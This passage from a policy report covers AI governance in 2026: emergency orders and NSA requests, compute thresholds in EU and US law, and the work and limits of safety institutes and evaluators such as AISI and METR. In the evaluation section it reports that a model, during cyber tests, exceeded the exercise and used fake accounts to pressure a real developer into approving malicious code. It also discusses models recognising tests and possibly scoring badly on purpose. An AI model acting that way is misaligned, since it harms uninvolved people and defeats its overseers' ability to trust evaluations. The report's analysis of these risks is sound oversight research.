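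The private arrangements continued after June. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had still not released. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that a watchdog group filed in September to see the framework.

### Asking laboratories to stop

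The government can also act quickly by making requests of companies. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the NSA.

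*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

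On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them promptly. The companies did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and withheld their methods. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

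The companies' measures make sense if the main danger is theft, since better security protects the findings whether or not the research continues. If the main danger is that a lab will produce a working attack, only a pause or tight limits on the research would address it directly.

A request has some advantages over the June order. The NSA could act before anyone depended on a product, so no customers lost service. The findings also prompted a public warning on December 2, which gave defenders time to change their systems, and officials did not need to stretch export law. But a request works only if companies report what they find and agree to cooperate. It also creates no enforceable rule, so policy latency remains. Outsiders can't easily check compliance, and there may be no formal decision for a court to review. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several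 models through reviews that resemble "a secret regulatory regime", though the article presents officials' handling of the encryption problem favourably.

### Proposals for a statutory power

Members of Congress have proposed giving the government clearer powers. A July 2026 House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would let the government block unsafe models, give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

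Anthropic circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The June order would probably have failed such a test. Officials had one report and a piece of exploit code that older models could also write, which is far short of proof of imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's draft would therefore have prevented a damaging mistake. But it might also delay a necessary order when officials have a credible but unconfirmed warning, because they might need several days of testing to prove how serious it was, and the model would stay online in the meantime.

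### Safeguards that would not slow the first order

Judicial review can come after the order. American federal courts can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, and such an order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could give the Commerce Department a similar power over models, with orders that take effect at once but lapse after 14 days unless the department persuades a judge to continue them.

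Under this rule, Lutnick could still have sent the letter on June 12. It would have expired on June 26, the day Commerce began to ease the controls, unless the government had produced its evidence. An expiry date would also have suited the official rationale of locking the model down for a few weeks while defences improved.

Commerce could also give reasons without delaying the order. It could send the company the technical report with the order and publish a short summary within a few days. The company needs the full details of a jailbreak to repair the model, but they should otherwise stay secret while the jailbreak still works. Commerce could state in the summary whether weaker models had passed or failed the same test, which would have answered the most damaging criticism of the June order. CAISI could run that comparison after the order took effect.

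A standard for judging jailbreaks would help too. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. Developers profit from keeping their models available, so they should not be the only ones setting the threshold for government action, but officials could use the same four criteria.

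These additions have drawbacks. Renewals can become routine, and a judge may defer to classified evidence that the company cannot see. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model may also prefer a private deal to a hearing. Anthropic objected publicly but complied and negotiated, and a customer, not Anthropic, went to court. An automatic expiry would help most with this reluctance, because the government would have to justify continuing the order even if the company were afraid to challenge it.

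## Compute thresholds in European and American law

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 2026 named the two models it restricted. A general law cannot do that, because most of the models it will cover do not exist yet, so most legislators have defined them by training compute instead. Extra duties start at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and at 10^26 in California and New York.

### Why legislators chose compute

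Governments worry about what a model can do, but nobody knows that for certain until after training, and testers often disagree even then. Before training starts, developers do know roughly how much compute they will use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pointed this out in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance, since a model of a given design generally improves with more compute, and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

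Compute is also fairly easy to estimate. BIS's technical notes give the method for a simple network. Each parameter takes about two operations to process a piece of training data and four more to learn from it. A model with N parameters and D pieces of data therefore needs about

6 × N × D

operations. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is about 3.3 × 10^24. A regulator could check this against the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, those chips could have done about three times as many operations. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so the two figures are consistent.

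A high threshold also spares small developers. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at tens of millions of euros, so a university department can be confident that it is below the threshold without legal advice.

### How a fixed number ages

Suppose a capability first needs C operations, and better methods halve that requirement every d months. After t months, it needs

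C × 2^(−t/d)

If C = 10^25 and, as an illustration, d = 8, the capability needs 10^25 × 2^(−3), or 1.25 × 10^24, after 24 months. A developer could then reach it with an eighth of the compute that triggers the European duties. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI now estimates, the figure after 24 months is about 2.8 × 10^23.

The Centre for Future Generations cites an older Epoch estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, the largest training runs grow about 20-fold in two years. A fixed threshold that once covered only frontier models will then also cover many models well behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first known model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 such models.

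The two errors require opposite corrections. After two years, legislators who started with a threshold of 10^25 would have to raise it to about 2 × 10^26 to keep covering only the frontier, or lower it to 1.25 × 10^24 to keep covering the same capability. The corrected numbers differ by a factor of about 160, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

Models with similar abilities can differ greatly in training compute. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same on Epoch's general index, but Epoch's compute estimate for GPT-5 was well above the European threshold, while its estimate for Kimi K2.5 was below it. Both estimates were below the American threshold of 10^26. For both models to fall below the European threshold, Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 would have to be more than six times too high.

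### Compute spent after pre-training

In pre-training, a developer trains a model on a huge body of text. The developer then improves it with further training on worked examples or by trial and error. European and Californian law count the compute used in both stages, but the total has become a worse guide to a model's ability as developers have shifted effort to the later stage. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the better model.

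Distillation causes a similar problem, because the student model benefits from compute that someone else spent on the teacher. Under BIS's Diffusion Rule, if more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations spent training it. A small student of a closed 10^26-operation model would therefore have counted as a 10^26-operation model. But BIS would first have had to detect the distillation, and Anthropic's experience with thousands of fraudulent accounts suggests that this would have been difficult.

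None of these laws counts the compute used to run a model after training. Many models do better on hard problems if they can reason for longer or make several attempts. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. Generating a billion tokens to solve a single problem would take only 7.4 × 10^19 operations, about one 45,000th of the compute used to train the model.

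Adding such amounts to the legal total would make no difference. A regulator would do better to require developers to test their models with a large reasoning budget, since an attacker with a valuable target would probably pay for one.

### The EU AI Act

European legislators took a long time to reach a threshold and then left long gaps before applying and enforcing the rules around it.

| Date | Step |
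|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, with no rules for general-purpose models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act, including the 10^25 threshold |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers |
| August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

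The threshold was 32 months old when the Commission could first issue a fine. With the illustrative halving time of eight months, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would by then have needed only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

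The Act provides a remedy both when the presumption wrongly covers a model and when it wrongly misses one. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. Under Article 52, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the duties stay in place if the Commission finds the argument unconvincing.

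The Commission can individually designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. The criteria include the model's benchmark results, size, training data and reach, which the Act presumes to be large once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can raise an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or has reached the level of capability the Act is concerned with.

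Designation is the Act's best way to cover models that an outdated compute threshold misses. The Commission could designate a model such as Kimi K2.5 without amending anything. But the presumption applies even if nobody at the Commission has noticed the model, whereas designation requires officials or panel members to find it, assess it and write a reasoned decision. For an open-weight model, those steps would come after publication, when the Commission can still impose duties on the developer but cannot recall the copies.

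#### Changing the number

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. It does so by delegated act, a kind of regulation that it can adopt alone. The Commission holds this power on a standing basis, but using it is slow. It has to consult experts from the member states and then send the act to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.

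The objection period alone lasts three to six months, close to the recent diffusion lag of around half a year. Over six months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about 40% at the illustrative rate and about 60% at Epoch's newer one. The Commission could partly avoid this problem by adopting a schedule of future thresholds in a single act, but the schedule would depend on a forecast of algorithmic progress.

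The Commission considered changing the threshold in 2025. Pinsent Masons reported early that year that DeepSeek's success had prompted the discussion. It is not obvious whether the threshold should have been raised or lowered. Covering DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have required lowering it to about a third of its level. But the Commission says its power to change the threshold is meant to keep it aimed at the most advanced models, which means raising it as training runs grow.

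The threshold still appears to be 10^25, the figure on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Leaving it there is defensible if the Commission intends the threshold to cover a wider group of large models and to exempt the harmless ones individually, but it turns a frontier rule into a rule for large models in general.

The threshold also affects companies that modify other developers' models. Pinsent Masons explains that a company takes on the systemic-risk duties if it uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP to modify a model. The Commission's AI Office knew of no modification that large when it set this limit. The fixed limit also becomes outdated over time, and a company that makes a dangerous change with little compute stays below it.

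#### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The changes delayed duties for high-risk systems, banned additional uses and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

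The Omnibus took just over eight months, which is surprisingly quick for a full legislative amendment. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the proposal to November 19, 2025, the provisional agreement to May 7, 2026, and entry into force to July 27. A delegated act with an extended objection period might take almost as long once the Commission had drafted it and consulted the experts.

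The Omnibus probably passed quickly in large part because a deadline was approaching. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on August 2, six days after the Omnibus took effect, and many companies wanted relief. An amendment extending the Act to more developers would have fewer powerful supporters and no such deadline, so eight months is a poor guide to how quickly the EU could tighten the threshold.

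### American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, introduced a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies training a model above it had to report to the government on their safety tests and on how they protected the model's weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. This was sensible because specialised models can be dangerous even when they are small. The order also required the Commerce Secretary to update the technical conditions regularly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

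California adopted the same threshold, 10^26 operations, in SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The total includes compute used for the original training run and for later modifications. Every developer of a model above the threshold must publish some information about the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

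SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, the first due by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour thresholds based on compute over those based on test scores. But the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass as a bill, so the review shortens only the time it takes to notice an outdated threshold.

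New York's RAISE Act reached almost the same position after being amended. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the original as covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. The final version keeps only the 10^26 threshold.

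The dollar test's one advantage was that the amount of computation needed to meet it would have risen automatically, because $100 million buys more computation each year. But it would have risen too slowly, because computation per dollar has grown far more slowly than the largest training runs.

New York now uses California's revenue test to decide which companies have the heavier duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that a new state office will be able to make rules under the Act. Those rules could help with details such as reporting, but the 10^26 compute threshold is set in the statute.

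Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host other developers' models, or build products on them, are not frontier developers. This exempts thousands of ordinary software businesses. It also exempts the companies that host the largest open-weight models, though a government could still regulate those hosts after the models are published.

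### The Diffusion Rule's moving threshold

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled chips and the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS chose that level because smaller models were already stored all over the world, and because government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities much easier. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights anywhere, with exceptions for trusted destinations and companies. People abroad could still have used the models over the internet. Lutnick's 2026 letter, by contrast, restricted foreigners' use as well.

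BIS did not control published weights, and it did not want to restrict closed models that were weaker than anything a foreign military could download. It therefore linked the control to the strongest open-weight model. Let K be the number of operations needed, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open one. The control started at

T = max(10^26, K)

If a company published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold T would rise to that figure. An American developer would then not need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert a closed model when a better one was free.

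An index like this avoids one error of a fixed threshold, because the export control stops covering models that have fallen behind publicly available ones. It also gives whoever publishes the strongest open model some influence over American policy. A Chinese company could loosen US export controls by releasing its model's weights, and so could an American company that wanted fewer restrictions on its own closed models.

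This matters less than it may seem, since the open release would already have given foreign users most of what the control was protecting. That argument is weaker for specific abilities, because BIS compared models on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and a closed model that is worse overall than an open one may still be better at hacking or biology. In mid-2026, open models also trailed closed models by about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones, so an index based on public tests would have lifted controls on closed models roughly four months too early.

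The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also specified, in the notes to its control list, that K "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Without this condition, better published methods would lower K, and a model that had been free to export might need a licence again. The condition gave exporters certainty, but it meant that the index corrected for open releases and not for algorithmic progress, the reason a fixed number had let capable models through in the first place. If T stood at 3 × 10^26 and methods then became twice as efficient, a developer could train a closed model with 2.9 × 10^26 operations that was far better than anything public, and export the weights freely.

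The index would not have been fully automatic either. Exporters could classify their own models only by using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. If neither existed, they had to ask BIS for a decision. A new open model would have changed the legal position at once, but exporters might have waited some time to learn how much it had changed.

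BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how any of this would have worked in practice. Morrison Foerster confirms that the control on weights was among the parts BIS removed in November 2026. The drafting shows some signs of haste. According to the explanation of the rule, a company could fine-tune an open model with up to 2 × 10^25 operations without bringing it under the control, but the limit in the binding text is 2.5 × 10^25.

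| Law | Threshold in operations | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Delegated act, with 3 to 6 months for objections |
| 2023 US order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biology | Commerce Secretary could revise it; revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | New state law, after a yearly recommendation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | New state law |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 or more | Rises with the best open-weight model; never enforced |

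### Objections and alternatives

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a legal threshold. Governor Newsom raised a similar concern in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that also set its threshold at 10^26. He warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones.

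A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light, so the two decisions are less inconsistent than they look.

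Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute on roughly this basis. It proposes using compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what the developer must do. This is a good answer to the complaint that a fixed number covers too many models, since a harmless model can pass its tests and leave the system with little burden on its developer. The approach does not help with capable models below the threshold, because the filter never selects them for testing.

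The European approach of combining a presumption with individual designation covers that gap but makes the law less predictable. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that "systemic risk" in the AI Act has become a flexible and uncertain legal category, used in place of knowledge that regulators lack. A developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP cannot be sure that it will stay exempt. That uncertainty seems acceptable for the few companies whose models come near the frontier, but smaller ones would benefit if the Commission stated clearly when it intends to designate.

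Legislators could instead set the threshold by capability. To limit hacking, for example, they could regulate any model that completes a particular simulated attack, however little compute training it took. Such a threshold would not become outdated as algorithms improve, and the tests can be cheap, as they were on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

A capability threshold would have to specify a success rate as well as a task, because a model may complete an attack only occasionally, as Kimi K3 did. The choice of test matters too, since DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro much closer to the frontier than the US government's did. If a high score brought legal duties, developers would have a reason to make their models score badly, so the government would need to run the tests itself and keep some of them secret. Testing a finished model also comes too late to protect its weights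 from theft during training.

Another alternative is to regulate companies instead of individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes placing duties on large AI developers, identified by measures such as research and development spending. A company's size changes more slowly than the compute needed for a given capability. The approach also suits risks that arise before any release, such as accidents with internal models or poor security.

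The California and New York laws adopt only part of this idea in their revenue tests. A company must also have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a rich developer with a highly capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 has no duties under either law unless another of its models exceeds the threshold. Revenue is also a poor measure of open-weight developers, which may give away their best work, and of start-ups that have raised billions of dollars but have nothing to sell yet. Research spending would identify both more reliably, although a foreign company's accounts may be hard to check.

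## Safety institutes and independent evaluators

Testing bodies can avoid much of the work that slows legislators, such as agreeing on a compute threshold or waiting through an objection period. Once a model passes their hardest test, they can start writing a harder one. Britain and the United States announced such bodies in November 2023, and private groups such as METR do similar work. Their results usually appear within weeks or a few months of a model's release, much sooner than any of the laws described so far. But the testers depend on developers for access, and developers are mostly free to ignore the findings.

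### Mandates and access

The UK institute began as a government taskforce in 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the first international AI safety summit. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and focused its work on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. It tests models and advises the rest of government, but has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay a release.

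The American body started as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security risks, including those from foreign models. It also relies on voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the new agreements let the government evaluate models before release, and that CAISI had renegotiated the older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

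CAISI took 30 months from its founding to reach agreements with all five companies. The EU took 38 months to turn the proposed AI Act into law, so voluntary access in the US took only eight months less than legislation in the EU.

Voluntary access can also disappear quickly. In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) includes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

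The companies did not object to the administration's request, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) ("The US yielded to Britain and allowed it to receive AI models for testing"). Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. By October 11 the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration had not needed a law to interrupt an allied government's testing of American models.

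### How long an evaluation takes

Testers can work fastest on a closed model when its developer gives them access before release. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. AISI published its first results soon afterwards in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had already restricted the model to vetted partners by then, so the published results did not cause that decision, though private findings may have influenced it.

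METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, the day Anthropic launched the model. METR was able to publish this quickly partly because it did less testing. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly, but Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to establish one. METR therefore also relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

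The evaluation did not hold up the launch. The Commerce Department's order came three days later.

Outside testers usually start testing an open-weight model only when its weights become public. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13, 2026, and DeepSeek had released V4 Pro in April. AISI published its tests of both in July, before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on July 27. When AISI published, GLM-5.2 had been public for at most about six weeks and V4 Pro for about three months. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way, but only after its weights came out. The advantage of waiting is that testers can run a downloaded model without sending their private tests to its developer.

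By then the results could help defenders prepare, but they could not affect the release.

The computing probably explains little of the delay. At AISI's estimate of $46 a run, ten runs of GLM-5.2 on a simulated network cost about $460. Preparing the model, checking strange results and writing them up probably take longer. Some results also stay private for a long time. AISI did not publish the lag it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025 until its July analysis, when even the newest of those models had been out for about nine months.

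METR also reviews developers' own risk assessments. It took 29 days to review Anthropic's February 11 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. METR received a revised version on March 3, nine days before it published the review. On May 8, METR published a separate review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and it again expected Anthropic to revise the text. These reviews improved Anthropic's explanation of the risks, but they were published after Opus 4.6 had gone on sale.

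| Subject | Evaluator | Starting date in 2026 | Results in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | METR | Release, June 9 | June 9 | None |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | METR | Report, February 11 | March 12 | 29 days |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Weights, June 13 | July | At most about 6 weeks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Weights, April | July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's misalignment risk | METR | Position as of July | October 20 | About 3 months |

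Most of these delays are shorter than the recent diffusion lag of about six months, but a three-month evaluation would still use up half of that lag before a government had decided whether to act.

### How tests age

Once a model solves the hardest task in a test, the test cannot show how much harder a task it could solve. AISI was close to this point within about five weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model completed both of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Later models could still improve on those success rates, but AISI needed harder networks to measure more advanced attacks.

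Faster progress shortens the useful life of a test. Suppose its hardest task takes k times as long as the longest task that current models can complete, and that this length doubles every d months. The test will last about

d × log₂(k)

months. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then cut the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. For a test with k = 4, the expected life falls from 16 months to 9.4. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, so a test written in February could have become too easy sooner still.

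AISI has mostly added tests rather than replacing old ones. By July 2026 it had 96 short hacking tasks, but it used only 70 of them to compare open and closed models because it wanted to include older results. Keeping the old tasks lets AISI measure trends, and adding new ones keeps the tests difficult for the best models. The Decoder reports that AISI also plans simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish a timetable for replacing tests. They seem to write new ones when the old ones no longer challenge models or when a public test becomes too easy to prepare for.

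Test results can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because someone may build better agent tools, the programs that let a model run commands, keep notes and retry failed steps. With better tools, the same model may complete tasks that it failed in the test. AISI did not try to optimise its set-up for GLM-5.2 or V4 Pro, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It also stopped each network run after 100 million tokens, though a determined attacker could pay for more. Failing a task in an evaluation is therefore weaker evidence about a model's abilities than completing one.

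A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. AISI's work on Mythos 5 shows how hard this is to rule out. In one hacking exercise, AISI gave the model internet access, as was then its standard practice, and Anthropic's safeguards for public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

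AISI reported the incident on August 4, eight weeks after the model's release, and published a further investigation on October 23. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. This makes the tests safer but may also make them easier for models to recognise.

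Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This problem is worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that completes a difficult attack clearly has the ability to do so, but good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model recognised the test.

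Summaries of the evidence also go out of date. The first full International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in October and November 2025 because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report. They cut the longest wait for new findings from about 12 months to nine, which is still longer than most measurements of the diffusion lag.

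### METR's review of Anthropic

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that as of July its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

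This reason for reassurance weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic already had Mythos 5.1 by late September, so METR's conclusion about July was not enough to show that the risk was still low when the review appeared.

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not have the wider access that Anthropic had since offered independent evaluators. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions.

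Much wider access gave METR a more current and better-informed view in its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5, when its findings were only weeks old. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers, so readers had to take more of the assessment on trust.

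A second METR review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low. But it also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If they had, the public learned of it from METR 113 days later.

### Whether advice without authority is enough

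Testing has an advantage over law when technology changes quickly. Testers can correct a bad test in the next round without asking a legislature, and a mistaken result usually does less damage than a mistaken ban. In Collingridge's terms, the control cost is low. The Commerce Department's June order cut off Anthropic's customers for 18 days, whereas a wrong estimate of a model's hacking ability would not have cut anyone off. Testing can still do harm, as the Mythos 5 incident showed, but AISI could change its practice without new legislation.

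Public results can also be useful without a binding rule. AISI's measurement of the lag gives companies an idea of how long they have to strengthen their defences, and they can start the day it is published.

However, developers can ignore advice and stop cooperating with the people who give it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to AI companies. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot send its regulator away.

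METR's October review is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, because it was openly critical and Anthropic allowed METR to publish it unredacted. But one review cannot show how Anthropic would respond if METR advised it to withdraw a profitable model.

Legal authority would not solve all of these problems. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so there is not yet much for an auditor to verify. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop such methods. The lack of settled methods is a good reason not to write today's tests into law, but it is a weaker objection to a legal right of access, since evaluators need access to develop better tests.

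Testing mainly shortens the first step of policy latency, which is noticing the problem. If an institute cuts that step from six months to one, but the government then takes 14 months to enforce a rule, the rule still arrives long after a half-year diffusion lag has ended. Non-binding testing is therefore useful despite slow rulemaking when developers or defenders can act on the results themselves, but does little when someone has to stop an unwilling developer.

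### Powers in late 2026

The European Union had gone furthest in giving testers legal authority. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

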